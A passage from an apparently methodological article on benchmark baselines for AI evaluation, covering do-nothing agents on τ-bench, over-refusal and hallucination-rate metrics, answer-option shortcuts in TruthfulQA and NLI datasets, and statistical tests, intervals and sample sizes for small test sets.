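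τ-bench also reports how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at a task. The do-nothing agent still scores 38%, however many attempts are required, because it behaves identically every time. Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that outputs the whole database, which contains any text the scorer might look for. This agent passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

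Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, later fed an empty run to the benchmark's published scoring program, and it passed 5 of 115 retail tasks (4.3%). The 6% in the earlier audit corresponds to about seven tasks. Changes to the task files could explain the difference of two tasks, and both figures are small. Zhang and colleagues did not recheck the airline tasks, where the problem is much larger.

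They also found that the scorer works well in other respects. It accepted a recorded successful run, but rejected the same run after they corrupted one change to the database, and rejected a run with a wrong answer in the reply. The weakness affects only tasks where the right outcome looks the same as doing nothing, so it matters more when such tasks make up a larger share of the total.

Some models have scored well below the do-nothing agent. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard lists two models from early 2025, GPT-4.1 at 16% (8 of 50 tasks) and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. If 19 of the tasks reward inaction, as the audit implies, GPT-4.1 failed at least 11 of them, most likely because it changed something it should have left alone. These models could still be more useful than the do-nothing agent, which fails every task that requires action.

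According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Anyone who drops the faulty tasks needs to rerun the do-nothing agent on the rest, because the share of tasks that reward inaction may have changed.

The successor, τ²-bench, still has many tasks on which the agent should refuse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses it partly for that reason, noting that these are the tasks on which scoring the outcome and scoring the behaviour give different results. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares two releases of the benchmark. The March 2026 release added a language model as a judge for most retail tasks, but the judge has anything to check on only 40 of the 114 tasks. The airline tasks keep the old combination of a database check and required text, so a do-nothing agent, which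 costs almost nothing to run, may well still pass some of them.

Few developers of agent benchmarks have run a trivial agent as a baseline. Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist for such benchmarks that includes reporting a trivial agent's result. Of the ten benchmarks they checked, only one met that requirement.

A more thorough solution is to build the tasks in pairs. *AgentAbstain* (2026) has two versions of each task, one in which the agent should act and one in which it should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

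A fixed policy that takes actions can also be hard to beat. Zhang and colleagues examined their own earlier benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable online service. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8. The software around the models handled retries, duplicates and the final submission, so the models had almost nothing to decide. The scorer also checked the form of the submission instead of the records. A well-formed submission with no records scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored as high as correct ones.

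The researchers then left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Scores for eight models now ranged from 0 to 0.974. A comparison with the script would have been enough to show that the original scores were a poor measure of the models.

### Safety scores that reward silence

A test that counts only harmful behaviour has the same weakness as the airline tasks. A model that refuses every request never helps anyone build a weapon, and an agent that takes no action never deletes the wrong file, so both get perfect safety scores despite being useless.

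Adding harmless requests helps only if the score gives them enough weight. In the earlier example of 80 harmful and 20 harmless requests, refusing everything scores 80%. A model that scores 82% might refuse 78 of the harmful requests and answer only 4 of the harmless ones, while another with the same score might refuse 64 and answer 18. Their balanced accuracies are 59% and 85%, but balanced accuracy does not show that the first model answers 2 harmful requests and the second answers 16. It is therefore better to report both the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

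For factual questions, the constant policy is to abstain, for example by replying "I don't know" every time. A test might report a "hallucination rate", defined as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions.

A model that always abstains gets a perfect rate of 0%. The rate also excludes the questions a model answers correctly, so a lower rate doesn't guarantee fewer wrong answers. The table shows four invented models on 100 questions.

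| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong | Right minus 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 30 | 3 | 67 | 4% | 27 | 21 |
| Often guesses | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 36 | −12 |
| Always answers | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 60 | 20 |

The model that always answers has the worst possible hallucination rate, yet it makes fewer mistakes than the one that often guesses, because it answers more questions correctly. If accuracy is reported alongside the hallucination rate, readers can work out how many answers were right, wrong or missing, and then decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, the model that always answers scores highest of the four. If a wrong answer loses three times as many, the cautious model is slightly ahead, and the one that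 often guesses scores lower than a model that never answers.

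## How much can be answered from part of the prompt?

A predictor that uses part of the prompt may score higher than a fixed answer if that part contains clues, such as one option that is longer or more carefully worded than the rest. This score is called the prompt-only baseline, and it depends a good deal on the choice of predictor.

### Prompting a model or training a classifier

The quicker method is to delete part of each item, usually the question if the test is multiple-choice, and ask a language model to answer anyway. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) told models to use "any strategy necessary", which makes it clear that guessing is allowed.

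The other method is to train a classifier on items with known answers. It can be as simple as a logistic regression on a few surface features, such as the number of words and negations in each option. The regression multiplies each count by a weight and turns the sum into a probability that the option is correct. A small language model trained on the options alone will probably find more clues, but it is harder to tell what they are.

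The two methods can give very different results. In their 2024 experiments, Balepur and colleagues compared Llama 2, which they only prompted, with T5, an older and smaller model that they trained on the options. On ARC, a set of school science questions, T5 roughly matched the majority-class baseline, and Llama 2 did clearly better. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a text, T5 scored 72.1% and Llama 2 scored 58.5%. This is likely because prompting relies on what a model learned earlier, while training on a dataset teaches it patterns in how that dataset's writers write.

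Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, both prompted and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer without seeing the questions. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 11%, it scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training. Without the question, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag, a corrected part of HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself. The trained model did better, scoring 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. An evaluator who had only tried prompting would have thought GoldenSwag much harder to answer without the question.

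A trained classifier needs to be tested on held-out data, which it did not see in training, because it could otherwise memorize the answers and score close to 100% even if the options contained no clues. Chandak and colleagues trained on a benchmark's own training questions if it had any, and otherwise trained on a random half of the test and scored the other half. Cross-validation makes better use of a small test. The evaluator divides the items into, say, five parts (folds), trains on four and scores the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been scored.

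Items that belong together should stay in the same fold. Suppose a test pairs a true and a false answer about whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If the classifier trains on the false answer and is tested on the true one, it may learn that answers about the Moon are false and get the true one wrong. A more flexible classifier might instead learn that the partner of a false answer is true. Either way, the score doesn't show how well the clues would work on a new question.

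The baseline is itself an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. The bootstrap can provide one. It draws items at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, recalculates the score, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Paired items should again stay together. In *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of TruthfulQA, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) resampled whole pairs. The interval for their classifier's AUROC ran from 0.691 to 0.740 with 790 pairs, and from 0.625 to 0.776 with a selection of 95 pairs.

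### Hypothesis-only tests

Much of the current work on prompt-only baselines goes back to 2018, when three groups tested datasets for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, crowd workers were given a photo caption as the premise and asked to write one hypothesis of each kind.

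Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against a majority-class baseline of 34.3%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% with a neural network. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, used Naive Bayes, a basic statistical classifier, and also found that hypotheses alone predict the labels.

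The clues came from shortcuts the workers took. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate it, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. To write a neutral hypothesis, workers often added a purpose or a reason that the caption didn't mention, which made these sentences longer. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample entailment contained "animals" and "outdoors", and words like these were among the strongest signs of entailment.

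Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. It beat the majority-class baseline on six and matched it exactly on the other four. On one of the six, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for a model that read both sentences.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. But a model that used only the classifier's clues would have got almost all the hard items wrong, so the 72.7% score also suggests that the full model made considerable use of the premise.

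### How models choose without the question

In 2024, Balepur and colleagues found that models given only the options beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of 12 cases. They tested three explanations, one of which was memorization. For that test, they showed the models the question but made all four options identical, left them blank or removed them, so that only a model that had memorized the correct letter could do well. The models beat the majority-class baseline only once, and barely. This is good evidence that they hadn't memorized the letters, but the test would miss a model that had memorized the wording of the correct answer.

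They next asked whether some options look right by themselves. The models judged each option separately as true or false. If a model called m options true, including the correct one, it got 1/m of a point, the chance of picking the correct one from those m at random. It got nothing if it called only wrong options true, and 0.25 if it called none true. On ARC and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together. The models must therefore have got some information from comparing the options, as when one option is an even number and the other three are odd.

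The last explanation is that models can work out what the question was. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as showing the options alone. They then read 50 cases in which Llama 2 had reached the correct ARC answer this way. In 43 of them, one of the options did answer the invented question, and 42% of these 43 questions had the same meaning as the original. Llama 2 had therefore recovered the real question in about 18 of the 50 cases, so other strategies explain most of its correct answers.

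Newer models seem to be better at answering from the options alone. In the 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues gave 12 models only the options from 1,000 questions on each of three tests. All of them scored well above guessing, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Written reasoning improved accuracy without the question in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and test, though it usually helped when models could see the question.

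The researchers also read the reasoning in 180 of the ARC attempts. When a model guessed at the missing question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the correct option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. A gap is to be expected, since a model that guesses the right question has a good chance of answering it. The written reasoning may also differ from how the model chose, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training.

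Inferring a missing question takes knowledge of the subject, so a high prompt-only baseline does not always mean the test is bad. Other strategies do suggest that the item is flawed. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other things belong in a kitchen, and the engine is the correct answer. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

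In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used the same ability to check for memorization. They showed 14 models only the options from 2,576 medical questions, asked for the missing question, and had another model judge whether each reconstruction matched the original. The strongest models succeeded on about one question in four. Their accuracy on the normal test held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, which suggests that remembered questions don't explain most of their scores. The check isn't conclusive, because a model might infer a question it has never seen or fail to reconstruct one it has seen.

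For trained predictors, the most useful recent figures come from Chandak and colleagues.

| Test | Guessing | Qwen3-4B, trained on options only | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 11% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMLU-Pro started from MMLU and used GPT-4 Turbo to write more wrong options. This more than halved the random baseline, but the prompt-only baseline rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. Extra options can make the original answer easier to recognize if a language model writes them in its own style. Some image benchmarks have a similar weakness, since models can answer many of their questions without the image.

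### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA provides several true and false reference answers to each question, many of them paraphrases of each other, which were originally written to help grade free-text responses. The first multiple-choice version reused these answers, with one true option and usually four or five false ones.

Some answer options in TruthfulQA paraphrase others, so a model can eliminate options without reading the question. If two options mean the same thing and only one option is correct, both are wrong. An option that implies another is also wrong, because if it were true, the other would be too. When most of the false options repeat one misconception, the option that differs from the rest is often the true one. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a decision tree built on such rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden, compared with about 22% for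 random guessing.

That figure assumes the rules are applied perfectly. It comes from 256 questions labelled by hand, with an error that probably makes it slightly too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules, the tree reached 66.6%, still about three times the random baseline.

In response, TruthfulQA issued the two-option version, with false answers that resembled the true ones in form and length where possible. It also compared models on the two versions. Nearly all did better with two options, and TruthfulQA inferred that models had not exploited the old clues much. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because guessing is right 50% of the time on the new version. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 75% on the new version and 61% on the old one. It would do better on the old version only if the clues made more than half of its guesses right.

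The new version also has clues, as the 83% in the table shows. In a September 2026 audit, Namjoo and colleagues looked for clues that people can understand, using six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, and how long and how varied those words are. A logistic regression on these features, without access to the questions, correctly labelled 68.9% of 1,580 answers as true or false, with an AUROC of 0.715.

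Negation was the main clue, and without it the AUROC fell to 0.592. The project's website, *judging by the cover*, reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly because many misconceptions are claims that something happens, so the truth is often that nothing does. A model that doubts every claim can therefore do well without knowing which claims are false.

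These clues are much stronger in some other tests and nearly absent in others. On HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with invented ones, the same six features gave an AUROC of 0.973, mainly because the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones average 2.3. On BoolQ, the AUROC was only 0.525.

### Pruning the clues

Namjoo and colleagues tried to repair TruthfulQA by removing the pairs that contribute most to the problem. For each pair, their algorithm measures how far the true answer differs from the false one on each feature, in standard deviations. It leaves out any feature on which the pair goes against the overall trend, then multiplies each remaining difference by the size of the classifier's weight for that feature and adds up the results.

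Suppose the weights are 0.6 for negations and 0.1 for word count, and true answers tend to have more of both. If a pair's true answer is two standard deviations higher on negations and one lower on word count, the pair scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Word count adds nothing to the score because it goes against the trend. A pair whose true answer is one standard deviation longer but otherwise similar scores 0.1.

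The algorithm removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier, and repeats this until the AUROC is 0.53 or less. It then restores any removed pair that doesn't push the AUROC back above that limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs. When the researchers scored the pairs only once, at the start, and removed them in that order, the AUROC never fell below 0.583. Gururangan and colleagues had described one reason removal is difficult. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then indicates one of the other two labels.

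On the remaining 476 pairs, the classifier labels 52.2% of answers correctly and has an AUROC of 0.528. The algorithm chose the pairs to lower this number, so it is weak evidence about other clues. Namjoo and colleagues also tried AFLite, a filter that targets patterns in embeddings (numerical summaries of a text). With the same number of pairs left, the six features still gave an AUROC of 0.603. A filter may leave clues it was not designed to find, so a language model trained on the options, like the one that reached 83%, would be a useful test of the pruned set.

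Pruning also changed what the benchmark covers. The algorithm kept 14 of the 16 questions about misquotations but only 6 of the 22 about superstitions, where "nothing happens" is a typical true answer. Superstitions are close to what TruthfulQA is meant to test, so removing most of them weakens the benchmark.

Pruning largely preserved the model rankings. Across 14 models, the rank correlation between the pruned and full versions was 0.915, where 1 would mean an identical order. Random subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full version, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. A high correlation is expected because the pruned version keeps 60% of the pairs in the full test. All 14 models were also fairly small and old, so the result is weak evidence about whether these clues affect the order of today's leading models.

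The pruned set has a clearer advantage as training data. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers to recognize true statements, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a typical true one. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7% after training on the full benchmark and 45.0% after training on the pruned one. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on these pairs, but none changed significantly on 131 pairs with no deliberate styling. Some of the classifiers had evidently learned the style of true answers, and pruning reduced this but did not eliminate it.

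### What a prompt-only baseline can prove

A test can have shortcuts even if a predictor that sees only part of the prompt does no better than guessing. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a dataset to show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two words together determine the label.

| Code in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
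|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so neither code alone helps predict the label. A model can get every item right from the two codes together, without using the meaning of either sentence.

Real data can have a milder form of this problem. On SNLI, a hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. For example, it learned that "The young boy is crying" is probably a contradiction if the premise ends in "camera", since children in such captions are usually smiling. A low baseline may also mean that the predictor was too weak. T5 found almost no signal in the ARC options, but larger models found some.

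A high partial-input baseline does not prove that models ignore the rest of the prompt when they can see it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with 600 inference items that simple predictors had got right. They edited the context to change the correct label, but kept the hypothesis, which contained the clues, the same. In one item, a girl walks an ox through a green field, so the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert is a contradiction. In the edited version, she rides the ox through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis is an entailment.

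A model that relied only on the clues would keep giving the old label and get nearly every edited item wrong. RoBERTa got about 73% of the edited SNLI items right, and about 75% of those from a related dataset. It was therefore using the context most of the time. But it had scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test, so the clues may still have caused some of its errors. Its lowest score was 42%, on items that the edit changed from neutral to entailment.

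Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether such clues affect how models rank on multiple-choice tests. They looked for pairs of existing questions with interchangeable options. For example, if the answer to one question is "the sun" and the answer to the other is "the rain", and each answer is a wrong option for the other question, both questions can use just those two options. A program that ignores the question and always prefers the same option then gets exactly one of the two right.

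From 7,611 commonsense questions, they built a set of 820 in this way and ran 12 models on both versions. The rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which compares how many pairs of models keep their order with how many swap, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so these values correspond to about four and three swapped pairs.

This is good evidence that none of the 12 owed its rank to the options alone. Clues in the options could still have raised their scores, because the order would stay the same if the clues helped all of them about equally. Comparing the accuracies on the two versions can't show whether this happened, since the new questions have two options and many of the originals had more.

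Those models also answered without reasoning first. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 models on 15 tests and finds that large models did much better when they could reason after seeing the options than when they had to answer in their own words. When models could reason only before the options appeared, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance without options.

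When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from the questions in their medical study, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Clues in the options probably explain only part of this drop. Options also show how specific the answer should be, and some questions, such as "Which of these statements is false?", can't be answered without them.

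## How many questions does it take to tell a small margin from luck?

A model with no ability can beat any of these baselines by luck, especially on a short test. The margin needed to make luck an implausible explanation depends on the baseline, the number of items and how independent the items are.

### Testing one score against a known baseline

The exact binomial test gives the probability that a guesser would do at least as well as the model. If a guesser gets each of n items right with probability c, the probability of exactly k correct answers is C(n, k) × c^k × (1 − c)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For the model that got 31 of 100 four-option items right, c is 0.25, and adding up this probability for every k from 31 to 100 gives a p-value of 0.104.

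Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is at most 0.05, so a score of 31 is not enough. The p-value is 0.069 for a score of 32 and 0.045 for a score of 33, so 33 is the lowest significant score.

This is a one-sided test because it counts only scores at least as high as the model's. A two-sided test also counts scores far below the baseline and allows 2.5% for each direction, which raises the cutoff to 35. The one-sided test suits checking whether a model beats chance, as long as the researcher chose it before seeing the score. The table gives the one-sided cutoffs for different numbers of questions.

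| Items | Lowest score significantly above 25% | Lowest score significantly above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 (38.0%) | 32 (64.0%) |
| 100 | 33 (33.0%) | 59 (59.0%) |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 61 (30.8%) | 112 (56.6%) |
| 500 | 142 (28.4%) | 269 (53.8%) |
| 1,000 | 274 (27.4%) | 527 (52.7%) |

The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so ten times as many items cut it to about a third. If we treat each score on the Vals AI table for GPQA Diamond as a single run, Command R+ just passes the cutoff with 31.06% and GPT-3.5 just misses it with 30.56%. That half-point difference is too small to conclude that one model has some ability and the other is guessing.

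On a short test, a score below the cutoff is weak evidence of guessing. A model with a true accuracy of 31% would score at least 33 out of 100 only about 37% of the time.

Published margins are sometimes too small to distinguish from luck. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can predict a range for an algorithm's performance. Claude's ranges were right 39.4% of the time, against 36.5% for random ranges, and the paper treats the 2.9-point gap as indistinguishable from chance. A gap of that size over a known baseline would need about 750 independent predictions to be significant.

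If the items have different numbers of options, the binomial formula is only approximate. You can instead estimate the p-value by simulating several thousand guessers and finding the fraction that score at least as well as the model.

### When the baseline is a score on the same items

A prompt-only baseline, unlike the random baseline, is an estimate. A program that gets 38 of 100 items right from the options alone could easily get 33 or 43 on another 100, and a significance test that treats 38% as exact leaves out this variation.

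The solution is to compare the model and the baseline item by item. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard choice for this. The test uses only the items that exactly one of the two got right. If neither is better, each of these items is equally likely to favor either, so the exact version of the test is a binomial test with c = 0.5. In both invented cases below, a model scores 46 with the full question and a predictor scores 38 with the options alone.

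| Items (of 100) | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 35 | 16 |
| Only the model right | 11 | 30 |
| Only the options-only predictor right | 3 | 22 |
| Both wrong | 51 | 32 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.029 | 0.17 |

The lead is eight points in both cases, but it is significant only in the first. An 11–3 split is unusual in 14 coin tosses, while a 30–22 split is ordinary in 52. The researcher therefore needs the results for each item, not just the two total scores, to run the test.

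The exact version of McNemar's test is a little too cautious when few items differ. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods on simulated tests of up to 100 items and recommends the "mid-p" version for right-or-wrong scores. This version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value in the first case to 0.018.

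### Error bars on small tests

Many papers show an error bar instead of a p-value. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s on n items. For 31 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is 4.6 points and the interval runs from 21.9% to 40.1%. The method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed.

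The normal approximation is poor when a test has few items. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 test results for each at several test sizes. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it even less often.

One reason is that the formula estimates the uncertainty from the observed score. If a model gets 20 out of 20 by luck, s(1 − s) is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Less extreme scores cause a milder version of the same problem, and sometimes the interval extends above 100%.

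Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that is compatible with the score, and it calculates the standard error from that accuracy instead of from the score. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 31 right out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 22.8% to 40.6%, close to the usual interval. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 100%. The Bayesian interval treats all accuracies as equally likely at the start and takes the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number right and 1 + the number wrong. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is usually wider than necessary.

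Researchers often use the bootstrap when they don't trust the formula, but it has the same weakness. If all 20 answers are right, every resample is also perfect, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small tests, and Arawjo found the same for most kinds of bootstrap. For the difference between two models on the same items, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. Arawjo recommends Bonett and Price's interval for this comparison because it did better in the worst cases than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired results.

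This matters much less for tests with thousands of items, where the usual formula works well. It also doesn't affect the exact binomial test, which doesn't use a normal approximation.

An interval is particularly useful when someone says that a model performs "at chance". If a model gets 26 of 100 four-option questions right, the Wilson interval runs from 18% to 35%, so the model may be guessing, or it may know the answers to more than a tenth of the questions.

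### Items that share a source

The methods so far assume that items are independent. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), they aren't, because a model matches three answers to three authors in each session. A guesser who uses each label once can get none, one or all three right, but never two, because two correct matches leave only the correct label for the third answer. The guesser still averages one in three, but the number right per session has a variance of 1, compared with 2/3 for three independent guesses. A binomial test on the individual answers would therefore give significant results too often. The paper avoids this by treating each session as one observation.

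More often, items are clustered because several questions are about the same passage. Clustering doesn't affect a guesser who picks afresh for every question, so the binomial test against random guessing remains valid. But a model may do well on one passage and badly on another, so its score depends on which passages are in the test. Error bars and comparisons with a measured baseline need to account for this.

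Miller recommends clustered standard errors. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, the calculation multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average, then adds these products to the usual variance. If a model tends to get the questions in a cluster right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which makes the test about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage.

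When planning a test, one can calculate the effective number of questions by dividing the actual number by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation. ρ is 0 when questions from the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 when they all have the same result. For ten questions on each of ten passages with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 100 questions have an effective number of 36.

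In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (November 2026), Qiu checked how well such predictions work on real results. One of the tests was GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of a school math problem by filling in a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from different numbers of templates and measured how much a small model's score varied.

| 100 problems drawn from | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
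|---|---|---|
| 100 templates | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 templates | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 templates | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 templates | 9.24 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, because the formula doesn't account for templates. With ten templates, two equally good models could easily differ by ten points if each got its own draw of problems. Adding more versions of the same problems hardly helps, since going from five to ten per template reduces the standard deviation by about 2%.

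The problem was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. The typical ρ was about 0.035, compared with 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

The simple design effect underestimated the increase in standard deviation on GSM-Symbolic by 13–21%, because it doesn't account for the 100 drawn templates being a large share of those available. A formula that accounts for this was typically within a few percent. One can estimate ρ from earlier models' results on the same test, and on SWE-bench Verified three earlier submissions worked nearly as well as ten. Qiu suggests multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This works better than resampling whole clusters when there are few clusters, since two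 projects provide very little information about how much projects differ.

### Asking the same question several times

Models often give different answers to the same question, so researchers can reduce noise by asking each question K times and averaging the scores. In Miller's analysis, the variance of the final score over n questions is (V + W/K)/n, where V is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success and W is the average variance of its scores on a single question. Increasing K reduces only the W/K term.

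If the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Asking each question twice then reduces the variance by a third, and asking four times halves it, but further repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds in total. For a comparison of two models on 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference one can reliably detect from about 13 points to under 8.

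Ten answers to each of 100 questions are not equivalent to answers to 1,000 questions unless the model guesses afresh every time, and a researcher can't assume that when testing whether the model is guessing. A model that always gives the same arbitrary answer to a question would turn one lucky guess into ten correct answers. It is safer to average the answers to each question first and treat the question as the unit of analysis.

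Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero makes it give the same answer nearly every time. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise, because the randomness may reappear as larger differences between questions. In one of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test where the questions' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

How much repetition helps also depends on what the score is meant to measure. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Enough repetitions can establish accuracy on the fixed questions almost exactly, but accuracy on the wider population remains uncertain because another set of questions might have been harder. A difference between two models can therefore be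 statistically significant for the test but not for the population it represents.

### Calculating the sample size

The best time to think about luck is before running the test. Suppose the baseline is c and we want an 80% chance of a significant result if the model's true accuracy is p. For a one-sided test at 5%, the cutoff is 1.645 standard errors above the baseline:

cutoff = c + 1.645√(c(1 − c)/n).

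The model's score varies around p. It has an 80% chance of passing the cutoff if the cutoff is 0.842 standard errors below p:

cutoff = p − 0.842√(p(1 − p)/n).

Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = [(1.645√(c(1 − c)) + 0.842√(p(1 − p))) / (p − c)]².

For a true accuracy of 30% and a baseline of 25%, the numerator is 0.712 + 0.386 = 1.098. Dividing by the difference of 0.05 and squaring gives about 480 items. If the true accuracy is 27%, the numerator is nearly the same but the denominator is 0.02, so the result is about 2,950 items.

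| True margin over the baseline | Baseline 10% | Baseline 25% | Baseline 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,470 items | 2,950 items | 3,860 items |
| 5 points | 250 items | 480 items | 620 items |
| 10 points | 70 items | 125 items | 150 items |

Detecting a margin half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. A lower chance baseline reduces the number needed because a guesser's score varies less when each guess is very likely to be wrong. If the questions are clustered, multiplying the number needed by the design effect gives a cautious estimate.

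Showing that a model beats a baseline takes more items when the baseline is itself a score on the test. If d is the share of items that only the model or only the baseline predictor gets right, and δ is the true difference between their accuracies, the number of items needed is about 6.18 × (d − δ²)/δ², where 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)². For a five-point lead over an options-only predictor, with only one of the two correct on 40% of items, this gives about 980 items, twice as many as for a known baseline of 25%.

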